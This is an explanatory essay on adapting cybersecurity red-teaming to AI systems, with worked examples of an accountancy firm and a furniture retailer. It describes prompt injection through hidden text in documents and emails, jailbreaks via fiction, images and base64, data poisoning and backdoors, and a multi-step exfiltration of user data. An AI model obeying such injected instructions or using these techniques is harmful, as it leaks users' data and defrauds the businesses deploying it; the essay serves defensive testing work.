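# Red-teaming AI with methods from cybersecurity: what carries over and what does not

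## What is a red team, and how did the practice reach AI?

A red team is a group of people who attack an organisation with its permission, imitating a real enemy, to test how well its defences work. Armies developed the practice, computer security adopted it, and AI companies and their regulators later borrowed the name. The term has a fairly settled meaning in computer security, where a red team imitates a particular kind of adversary and tests the whole defence, including whether anyone notices the attack and how they respond. People use the term more loosely in AI, where it means adversarial testing of a model or of a system that contains one, though some of the work given that name involves no enemy.

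### Three tests of one network

An accountancy firm with twelve employees might have a website where clients upload their papers, a file server full of tax records, a mail system and an old printer.

The cheapest test is a vulnerability scan. A program checks every machine on the network against a catalogue of known flaws. An hour later the owner has a list: the file server runs software with a published flaw, the printer still has its factory password, and there are thirty lesser items. The program has not broken into anything, so the owner can't tell which items matter.

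A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system within a set time. The firm hires a tester for a week, and both sides first sign rules of engagement that set the scope, the permitted methods, the conditions for stopping and the form of the report. The scope covers the website, server and printer but not the employees' home computers. By Wednesday the tester has used the published hole to open a client's file and found that the printer gives no access to anything else, so the owner knows what to fix first.

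A cyber red team starts from a threat model, an explicit statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Here the attacker might be a criminal gang that wants tax records for false refund claims and has a month to get them. The team ignores most of the scanner's list. One member phones the receptionist, poses as a client who can't get the upload page to work, and emails a file. The file gives the team control of the receptionist's computer, and from there the team copies a few records each night. At the end, the owner gets a dated account of the attack, including a problem no scan would have found. An alarm went off on the fourth night, but the warning went to the mailbox of someone who had left the firm in spring.

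*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between penetration testing and red teaming. Penetration testers measure the risks on a target's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. Red teamers look at technology, people and procedures together.

The defenders are the blue team. *Red Team/Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a white team, which referees the exercise. The entry also uses "blue team" for independent reviewers who examine a network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists it among the newer methods. At the accountancy firm, the attackers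 would try one step, ask the person who runs the network whether anything showed up, help to fix the alarm and try again. The firm learns faster this way, but because the attack is no longer a surprise, it learns less about what its staff would notice on a normal day.

### From war games to tiger teams

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The American usage may come from this game. The phrase "red team" dates from the United States in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran Cold War simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

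Red teams began in computing for a different reason. Early machines ran one person's program after another. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use a machine at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that this put strangers' programs side by side in the same memory. At a 1967 conference, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that such programs "must be considered to be hostile". By then, RAND had tried to get around the controls of some early time-sharing systems for the government.

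The groups that did this work were called tiger teams, and they were very good at it. Between about 1972 and 1974, a team from the US Air Force and the research organisation MITRE attacked Multics, the time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of the system's developers recalls on Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting.

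Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the Air Force, noted that no known tiger team had yet failed. He was still sceptical of the method, because the result depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever did fail to get in, Anderson wrote, the security of the system would still be unknown. The report recommended designing security into the machine from the start. Anderson's objection applies to every red team since, and AI has made it harder to overcome.

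The practice spread anyway. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the NSA set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency created a "Red Cell" to think through unconventional threats. Cyber red teams in the same period moved beyond isolated penetration tests to physical break-ins and the deception of staff. (These authors place the term "tiger team" in the 1990s, two decades after Anderson used it.)

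Many people in commercial security came from the hacker scene. Singh and colleagues date the change in hackers' standing to 1998, when the US Senate invited the hacker group L0pht to testify. Companies were still more likely to threaten outsiders who reported flaws than to pay them, but by the early 2010s companies such as Google and Facebook were running bug bounties, which pay for these reports.

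### The same firm buys an AI assistant

Suppose the accountants buy an AI product. The model is the trained program at its centre, which receives a client's question about a deadline and produces a reply. The AI-enabled system is the model together with the software, data, tools and people it works through, here the mailbox, the client files and the accountant who reads the drafts. A product that can use tools to take actions over several steps is an agent. When told to chase missing papers, it searches the files, writes to clients and puts reminders in the calendar. An accountant who must approve each message before it goes out is a human in the loop.

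An attacker can target each part. In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules. For example, if the model refuses to tell an employee how to forge an invoice, the employee might get the answer by asking for a scene in a crime novel. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material the model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. The victim is usually the user. A client's uploaded document might contain white text on a white page telling the assistant to send the last ten tax returns to an outside address.

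Data poisoning happens before the firm has bought anything. An attacker tampers with the training data to change how the model behaves, for instance by adding false examples that train a fraud detector to accept one supplier's invoices. If the detector fails only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain phrase on the invoice, the attacker has planted a backdoor.

### How the name reached AI

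Researchers were attacking AI models well before anyone called it red-teaming. From about 2013, they showed that they could make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to see. They called such inputs adversarial examples. They did much of this work on their own machines, attacking a model with no network around it and no defenders to notice.

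*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before, made the link to security practice. It listed adversarial examples and data poisoning among the weaknesses that attackers might exploit in AI systems, and it urged AI researchers to learn from cybersecurity. Its list of methods to "explore and potentially implement" began with red teaming, followed by formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) and the responsible disclosure of flaws. Two years later, Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations, released the catalogue of attacks on AI systems now known as ATLAS.

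Language models made it possible to red-team without any skill in breaking into computers. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would provoke another into bad answers, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk its models into harmful replies. When OpenAI described the expert testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that "red-teaming" had come to include work that might better be called stress-testing.

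Some companies kept more of the older meaning of "red team." In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several firms' accounts of their red teams. Google said its team covered model theft and backdoors as well as prompts. NVIDIA said its team examined the whole development process and used tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure.

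Governments defined red-teaming broadly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described AI red-teaming as structured testing "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and its examples included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Under that definition, a flaw counts even if no adversary would bother to exploit it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues offered nearly the same definition that year.

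### DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

The first large public demonstration of AI red-teaming took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. With White House support, the organisers let 2,244 people test eight language models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the developers included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), reports over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics.

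Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, judges accepted 76% of those meant to produce faulty mathematics, 61% of those meant to produce false geography, and 20% of those meant to make a model excuse human rights violations. More than half succeeded in the challenges about extracting a hidden credit card number or gaining administrator rights at a fictitious firm. Contestants chose which attempts to submit, so these percentages don't measure how often a model fails when someone tries to make it fail. The eight targets also differed, since some vendors supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection, according to OODA Loop's reprint.

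Hacking helped surprisingly little in the contest. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then the best-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Starting from a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the model described Qatar as having large reserves of ore. This is a real failure and worth knowing about, but a cyber red team would hardly recognise the question as an attack, since anyone who sincerely believed the premise could have got the same answer.

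Writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) judged that the event had shown external red-teaming could be adapted to AI at scale. The organisers were still analysing the data at the time, but the event had certainly shown that a crowd can find failures at scale. The next year's event addressed the problem of whether a single failure means anything.

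In 2024 the only target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and participants had to show that it departed from its model card. One of the winners, in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, compares that document to the nutrition label on food. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, usually because the submissions showed only one instance of a known kind of failure. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so one bad answer may be chance. The judges wanted evidence that a type of input regularly produced bad answers.

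Security people found this frustrating, since in their field one working break-in is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. The judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because contestants could mass-produce them. One security engineer was annoyed when the judges turned down his single prompts, did well from the $50 awards, and was annoyed again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. He then built more systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350.

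While processing the reports, McGregor and colleagues also discovered a fault in their own set-up. They used a separate filter, WildGuard, to catch harmful requests. The organisers had configured it to ask OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. The contestants were therefore partly measuring how the filter and the model were connected.

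Later contests have targeted agents. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute and counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, was about 3.4%. An attacker can usually try thirty times, so the chance of succeeding at least once can be much higher.

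### Three activities under one name

After the 2023 event, CSET asked what AI red-teaming meant and observed that prompting a chatbot into misbehaviour was closer to stress-testing software than to imitating an intruder. A year later, CSET (2024) found that the term had mostly come to mean adversarial testing by prompt. People at the conference treated attacks on the model's surrounding software as a separate kind of evaluation. Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities are also called red-teaming, so the term covers three different activities.

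The accountants' assistant shows how much they differ. Someone attacking the deployed system tries to steal the tax records, and may get them through a poisoned document, a stolen password or a careless employee. This is the closest to what a cyber red team does.

Someone eliciting forbidden content uses the chat window to try to get a reply that the developer's rules prohibit. Deciding whether the attempt succeeded takes some judgment. The DEF CON panel found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or the country's laws.

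A capability tester examines what the model could do for someone under no restrictions, such as break into the firm's network by itself or give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The test doesn't have to involve getting past any defences. From a positive result, the developer can conclude that the model needs strong safeguards, but not whether the existing ones work.

Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the others. A model that refuses every forbidden request may still forward ten tax returns to a stranger, because forwarding files is an ordinary task for an office assistant. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed were keenly aware of this gap. One, who came from cybersecurity, said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," and explained that it was to tell organisations they needed a risk assessment.

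Researchers disagree about what to do with the term "red-teaming." Singh and colleagues would rather see people experiment with many methods than argue over terms, noting that military red teams were never standardised either. Majumdar and colleagues want the practice to cover a system's entire life, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all, though a practice that broad is hard to distinguish from general risk management. CSET worries that a law requiring "red-teaming" without defining it would leave each company to decide which of these tests to run. This concern is more practical and probably the one that matters most to a regulator.

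## Which parts of a cyber engagement carry over to AI?

A cyber red team agrees the scope and rules with its client, decides which attacker to imitate, gathers information, scans for weaknesses, exploits some of them, moves further through the network and writes a report. Each of these stages is also useful for an AI-enabled system, and large parts of the work need no change because most of what surrounds a model is ordinary software. The model itself requires harder adaptations, because it can cause harm without anyone having broken in and may fail on one attempt but not the next.

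For example, a furniture retailer might hire a red team for three weeks before launching an AI assistant on its website. Customers will ask the assistant where their sofa is and send it photographs of broken chair legs. The retailer rents the model from an outside developer and has connected it to a chat page, a searchable collection of help articles, the order database, and a tool that pays refunds of up to £100 without human approval. An employee approves larger refunds after reading the assistant's summary of the case.

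### Agreeing the scope and rules

The rules of engagement for this job would look familiar to any cyber red team. They set the scope and methods, name someone to phone if the website goes down, and settle what happens to any customer data the team obtains. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists what each side owes the other. The client states its goals for the test and the threats that worry it most, and gives the testers reasonable legal protection. The testers stay within the agreed bounds and report what they find. The paper argues that AI red teams often work without any such agreement.

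Permission is more complicated than usual. The retailer can let the team attack its own chat page, but the model runs on the developer's computers under the developer's terms of use. According to Sinha and colleagues, the leading providers' terms often give no protection to people who do security research in good faith. The team should therefore get the developer's consent too, or it may find its accounts blocked for abuse in the first week. (Cyber red teams know a version of this problem from clients who rent their servers.)

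The two sides also have to settle what counts as a successful attack. Everyone in a network test agrees that a stolen customer database is a problem, but with an AI assistant they need to decide in advance whether it matters if the assistant swears at a customer, invents a more generous returns policy or recommends a competitor's sofas. They should also agree on how often a failure has to recur before it goes into the report, a question that caused much friction between judges and contestants at DEF CON in 2024.

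Some AI tests need people a cyber team wouldn't normally employ. If the scope includes conversations with customers in distress, Sinha and colleagues advise the team to consult psychologists and limit the testers' exposure to disturbing material.

### Choosing an attacker

A threat model for the retailer might start with a refund fraudster who has a dozen accounts, plenty of patience and no technical training. It might also include a thief who wants to know which addresses will soon receive expensive deliveries. Cyber red teams build such profiles from evidence about real attackers, and this method carries over to AI unchanged.

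Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams seldom specify a realistic attacker. Much research on jailbreaks doesn't say who the attacker is, or ignores an easier way to reach the same goal. If a retailer's jailbroken assistant explains how to pick a lock, the retailer will be embarrassed, but a burglar could have found the instructions with a web search. The red team's time is better spent testing the assistant's refund tool.

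The choice of tools limits what a team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank whose testers carry lockpicks. The testers can test the doors, but the lockpicks will look suspicious to any employees they try to deceive in conversation. Likewise, a team that brings only a list of jailbreak prompts to the retailer will test little beyond the chat window.

The fullest published account of how a company red-teams AI comes from Microsoft, which set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The targets were either bare models that customers reach through Microsoft's cloud or whole systems, such as apps, plug-ins and the assistants that Microsoft calls copilots. In 2021 the team worked mainly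 on application security. Since then it has spent a growing share of its operations on harmful content, which now includes hate speech, bias and bad advice to vulnerable people.

The team describes every attack under five headings. The table applies them to three of its own examples.

| Heading | Hidden text in an email | Flaw in a video service | User in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's mail | A generative AI application that processes videos | A chatbot |
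| Actor | A scammer | A malicious user | A person with depressive thoughts |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Send an email with hidden instructions to output a malicious link | Scan the service, then upload a specially written video file | Hold a variety of long conversations |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Outdated video software | Poor safety training |
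| Impact | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Access to internal resources | Harm to the user's mental health |

A cyber red team wouldn't include the last column, since the person in it isn't attacking anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues include such people deliberately, because they think it is probably worse for a system to give harmful content to someone who stumbled on it than to someone who worked hard to get it. The retailer's equivalent is an assistant that agrees with a customer who misremembers the returns policy.

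Although impact comes last in the scheme, the Microsoft team recommends starting there and working backwards. The retailer would start with the risk of losing money through the refund tool, then look for ways a fraudster could cause that loss, including ways that don't involve the model.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

After choosing an attacker, a cyber red team can look up how such people operate in ATT&CK, a public catalogue that MITRE maintains. It is divided mainly into tactics, the things an attacker needs to achieve, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Techniques are the ways of achieving each tactic, and a procedure is the exact series of steps in a particular attack. For instance, when the red team in the accountancy firm emailed a file to the receptionist, the tactic was initial access and the technique was phishing. The shared names let a red team say precisely what it did and defenders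 check which techniques they would notice.

MITRE modelled ATLAS on this catalogue and intends people to use the two together. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the older models of attack remain essential but don't fully capture the routes that AI opens up.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, so the overlap is large. The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from using a product that contains the model to knowing the model's internals completely. It also includes access to the place where the model's data comes from, as when someone puts an object in front of a camera. Staging means preparing the attack. For example, attackers might train a substitute model on their own hardware and practise on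 it, which the victim has little chance of noticing.

MITRE added some of the oldest ideas in network intrusion to its ATLAS catalogue only recently. It added privilege escalation (getting more permissions than one started with) and credential theft in October 2023, command and control in April 2024, and lateral movement (going from one system to the next) in October 2025. MITRE presumably added them late because companies had only recently connected their models to much that an attacker would want to reach.

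Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS in the phase of work that ended in April 2026, and that MITRE moved to monthly releases. To help users such as the retailer decide which attacks to worry about, each technique is now labelled Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in rising order of maturity. A team with three weeks would sensibly start with the Realized techniques. The same project has written playbooks for imitating attacks on AI-enabled systems. One of the first covers prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which is close to what the retailer needs.

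A team that uses both ATT&CK and ATLAS must translate between their terms. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS still uses the old name. The division between the two catalogues is also changing. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI to its main catalogue for company networks.

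### Reconnaissance and scanning

Much of reconnaissance carries over unchanged. The team reads the retailer's job advertisements, finds out who runs the website and works out what software it uses. ATLAS adds some places to look, including research papers, engineers' blogs and public collections of models and data. If one of the retailer's engineers has named the model in a blog post, the team can rent the same model, write similar instructions for it and practise for days without leaving a trace in the retailer's logs. The team can also ask the assistant what it can do.

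A model's abilities determine which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger models can often read it, so an attacker may be able to use it to smuggle in a malicious instruction. A smaller model that can't read base64 is immune to this attack, and testing for it would waste the team's time. Similarly, a model that is good at following instructions may also be easier to jailbreak.

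Scanning the retailer's website works exactly as it did on the accountants' network, and a team shouldn't skip it just because the product has a model inside. When Microsoft's team scanned the video service in the table, it found an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. With a specially written video file, an attacker could make the server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach, and might then gain higher privileges. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, has nothing to do with AI. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

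A team that had spent the whole operation on prompts would have missed this. The retailer's assistant accepts photographs, so the team should find out which program processes them and which version it is. Microsoft's account doesn't show how often the ordinary flaw turns out to be the important one, because Bullwinkel and colleagues picked five cases from more than 80 operations and don't give a count. They also mention that outside researchers reconstructed private replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The replies were encrypted in transit, but the researchers could guess the words from the length of each piece. Retraining the model wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in how the service transmitted its data.

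Scanning the model itself is harder. The nearest equivalent to a vulnerability scanner is a program, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, that sends a large number of known attack prompts and counts the bad replies. When a vulnerability scanner finds an old version of FFmpeg with a published flaw, the team knows what the flaw is and how to fix it, but a bad reply from a model shows only that the prompt worked once.

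### Exploitation

The team can now begin its attack. Cyber red teams already have the skills to guess an employee's password or exploit the photograph program. Attacking the model takes different skills, though perhaps not the ones that academic research suggests.

Much of that research has used gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute them can build an input that pushes the model towards a chosen output. This takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, and the retailer's fraudster has neither. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), as summarised by Bullwinkel and colleagues, reports a manual review of 100 suspicious web pages that had got past a phishing detector, a model that tries to recognise fake websites. The people behind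 the pages had used simple tricks such as cropping a company's logo, stretching it or masking part of it.

Microsoft's operators had much the same experience in one operation, when they tested a model that takes both text and pictures. The model usually refused when they typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they wrote the request across an image. This would be an obvious test for the retailer's assistant, since customers send it pictures all day.

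This is good evidence about what works now, and a reason to try the simple attacks first. It is weaker evidence about what will work later. Simple tricks are popular because they succeed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves say that attacks requiring more effort are rare because most models are easy to jailbreak. If developers make the simple tricks fail, some attackers will turn to better ones. Attackers also use AI to automate parts of their work, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so methods that require an expert today may soon not require one.

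An attack on the model has to meet the standard the DEF CON judges set in 2024, whatever the method. A team that gets the assistant to grant an undeserved refund needs to repeat the attack in new conversations and with slightly different wording before reporting that it works reliably.

### Moving onward

A break-in is usually only the beginning of a cyber engagement, as it was at the accountancy firm. It makes sense for the team to keep going after the break-in at the retailer too, but there it may control only some of the text that the model reads, rather than a machine. What it can reach from there depends on the tools and permissions that the retailer gave the assistant. MITRE warns, in its entry on lateral movement, that AI agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

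One of Microsoft's operations went through several steps like this, with all the prompts written by hand. The team first asked an application questions in a language with little training data, which got it to reveal the names of internal functions in its code. Next, the team planted instructions in material the model would read, and the model wrote a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent private user data out of the system. A tester who only looked for offensive replies would have seen nothing wrong with the first two steps, since a list of function names and a short script are both normal output for a model.

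The retailer's defenders face the same difficulty. A fraudulent refund looks like any other refund, and the conversation that led to it may look like an ordinary complaint. The red team can still test detection in the traditional way, by seeing whether anyone notices, but the test is of little use unless the retailer records what the model read and which tools it used.

### Reporting

A good report on the assistant, like a good report on a network, gives a dated account of what the team did, the steps for repeating it, and an argument about how serious each finding is. Sinha and colleagues describe reporting as joint work, in which the red team demonstrates the flaw and makes a fair case for the risk, and the client helps develop a fix. Microsoft divides the labour more sharply, leaving fixes to the product teams.

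For findings about the model, the report should also include the full conversation, the model version, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. Without these, the retailer can't check later whether a change has helped. Some model flaws have no known patch, so Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general class of flaw separately from each way of exploiting it. The retailer might then block a trick that uses hidden text in photographs and still prepare for others, for instance by lowering the refund limit.

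### Counting the papers

Sinha and colleagues believe that the two communities each do half of this work. Their evidence comes from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), a review that several of them wrote for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The review covered 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, and recorded which stages of an engagement each one mentioned.

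All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None reported agreeing the terms beforehand, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security vendor's summary of the review, says that 93 of the 99 AI papers used only direct prompts and 8 reported disclosing flaws responsibly. It also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, which doesn't obviously fit with 93 out of 99, so these figures call for some caution.

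The zeros describe what people publish, not necessarily everything red teams do. Researchers get papers accepted for new attacks, so nobody would expect a paper about a new jailbreak to cover signing the contract. Commercial red teams usually owe their clients confidentiality, so most of their engagements never reach a journal. Microsoft's video case includes both a scan and the exploitation of ordinary software, so some AI red teams do these things. The sorting may also account for part of the result. If a cyber red team published a paper about breaking into a company through its chatbot, a reviewer might well classify it as AI red-teaming.

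A newcomer who studied AI red-teaming only from those 99 papers would learn many prompts but nothing about rules of engagement.

### Should AI have red teams of its own?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming. Their main argument is that attackers take whichever way in is easiest. The refund fraudster might use a prompt or a weak password, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating the fraudster. Testing each part separately isn't enough either, because components that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, and a careful design can make a secure system out of insecure parts. For example, the retailer's model may be easy to fool, but if the refund tool checks each claim against the delivery record, fooling the model may gain the fraudster very little.

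They also point out that cyber red-teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, and they expect that extending its tools and habits to AI will take fewer resources than starting again. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues similarly in *AI Red Teaming*, which urges people who evaluate AI to avoid "reinventing the wheel" and to learn from four decades of software testing. However, CISA treats AI red-teaming as one part of testing and evaluation in general, which does not imply that cyber red teams should run AI red-teaming.

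Other people think AI differs enough to need its own arrangements. Sinha and colleagues report proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and for separate bug bounties with their own rules, along with the worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing fast. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, argues that traditional security measures aren't equipped for systems that behave unpredictably and absorb biases. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, a company that sells AI security, and has an obvious interest in the point. (The Software Engineering Institute, for its part, publishes a guide to coordinated disclosure, and is recommending a tradition it helped to build.)

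CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* makes a more disinterested version of this argument. It holds that prompt-based testing and traditional cyber red-teaming need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other. This seems right, since someone who spots an outdated copy of FFmpeg has no special ability to judge a chatbot's reply to a person thinking of suicide. But a single team can employ both kinds of people, as Microsoft's does when it brings in outside experts, so the differences between the tests don't by themselves require separate institutions.

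Sinha and colleagues reply to those who would keep AI red-teaming separate from cybersecurity that attackers follow the path of least resistance, whatever the differences between AI and other software. This is convincing for fraud and theft, so the case for a merger is strongest for security. It is weakest for the harms that ordinary users meet by accident, because no attacker is involved. For example, Microsoft's team once asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, made 50 images for each prompt, and counted the men and women by hand. Experience of breaking into networks would not have helped much with the counting or with deciding what result would be acceptable.

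Majumdar and colleagues think both camps start too late. In their view, a red team's job is to question a project's assumptions, and people have already made the most important ones by the time there is a product to attack. They propose work at two levels. At the system, or macro, level, the red team follows a project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the model, or micro, level, the red team looks for the model's limits and inherent risks.

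At the retailer, a red team at the inception stage would ask whether a better delivery-tracking page might answer most customers' questions without any model. It would also ask the managers what the assistant must never do. During design, it might challenge paying refunds without a human in the loop. Years later, when the retailer replaces the assistant, the team would ask what happens to the customers' conversations in the backups. Findings are supposed to pass between the levels. If the model testers discover that text in a photograph can trigger a refund, the people looking at the whole system should reconsider the refund tool. The model testers should also use those people's concerns about refunds to decide where to concentrate.

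Anderson gave the Air Force similar advice in 1972, and there are good practical reasons to follow it. A red team that arrives three weeks before the launch can recommend removing the refund tool, but by then the retailer has paid for it and perhaps advertised it. However, managers decide whether to build something at all, and they may not want a red team's opinion. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would require organisations to change how they work. They also warn that cybersecurity practices, on which they draw heavily, may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

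## What changes when the target is a learned model instead of written code?

Suppose the retailer's red team has two findings after its first week. A specially written image file made the photograph program send a request to an internal server, and a chat message got the assistant to refund £80 for a lamp that had arrived undamaged. The next morning the team tries each attack twenty more times. The image file works every time, and the chat message works once.

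Once the retailer confirms that the image file triggers the flaw, that result holds until someone changes the program. The chat message works only some of the time, so the retailer has to estimate how often it succeeds, which is harder to measure and much easier to misread.

### Why an attack on a model works only some of the time

A conventional program is a list of instructions that someone wrote, and a computer that runs it from the same state with the same input goes through the same steps. Some exploits are less dependable, such as those that need two processes to reach a file in the wrong order, but the attacker can usually work out what conditions the exploit needs and create them.

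A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new piece, to calculate the probabilities for the next. If the reply to the fraudster's message has a 95% chance of starting with an apology and a 5% chance of starting with "Certainly", about one conversation in twenty will get the second opening, which may lead to a refund.

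The retailer could have the software always choose the most likely next piece of text, which would remove most of the variation between identical runs. This wouldn't help much, because attackers rarely face identical runs. The model's input also includes the date, the order details and the help-article search results, and a change in any of them can change the reply.

### Why nobody can read the flaw in the weights

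A tester who has the refund tool's source code can look for the flaw directly. If the programmer forgot to check that the order belongs to the customer, the check is missing from a particular place in the code. Sinha and colleagues attribute common software vulnerabilities to specific, isolated mistakes like this one.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the output is close to what the developer wants. If a model gives a wrong answer about refunds, there is no faulty line of code to find, because no programmer wrote a rule about refunds. Each weight contributes to replies on many unrelated subjects, and a weakness for a certain kind of message may depend on many weights at once. Sinha and colleagues point out that people understand models mostly by observing their inputs and outputs, although research on the internals has made some progress.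 They add that some ordinary software is opaque too, such as when a vendor supplies only the compiled program. However, a patient engineer can often reconstruct how a compiled program works, because a person designed its logic.

A tester with the model's weights can use gradients to find an attack input that works, but the search doesn't show why it works, so the tester still can't tell which other inputs would. Most of the time, testers have to try inputs and count how many work.

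### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate is specific to the test session and may differ in another, so they recommend repeated runs. They also say the attacks should suit the product. A retailer, for example, would learn little from a rate based on requests for banking secrets.

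From the rate, the team can work out how much an attacker gains by trying again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2% and 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting through. At the 3.4% rate from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, an attacker who tries thirty times would have a 65% chance.

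| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A fraudster with a dozen accounts could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. Whether one success matters depends on what the fraudster gains from it. One undeserved refund costs the retailer at most £100, but one successful attempt to extract the delivery addresses might reveal all of them at once.

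### How much a clean test rules out

Now suppose the team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the highest rate that could plausibly lie behind this result. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual convention of 95% confidence, the team can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean attempts.)

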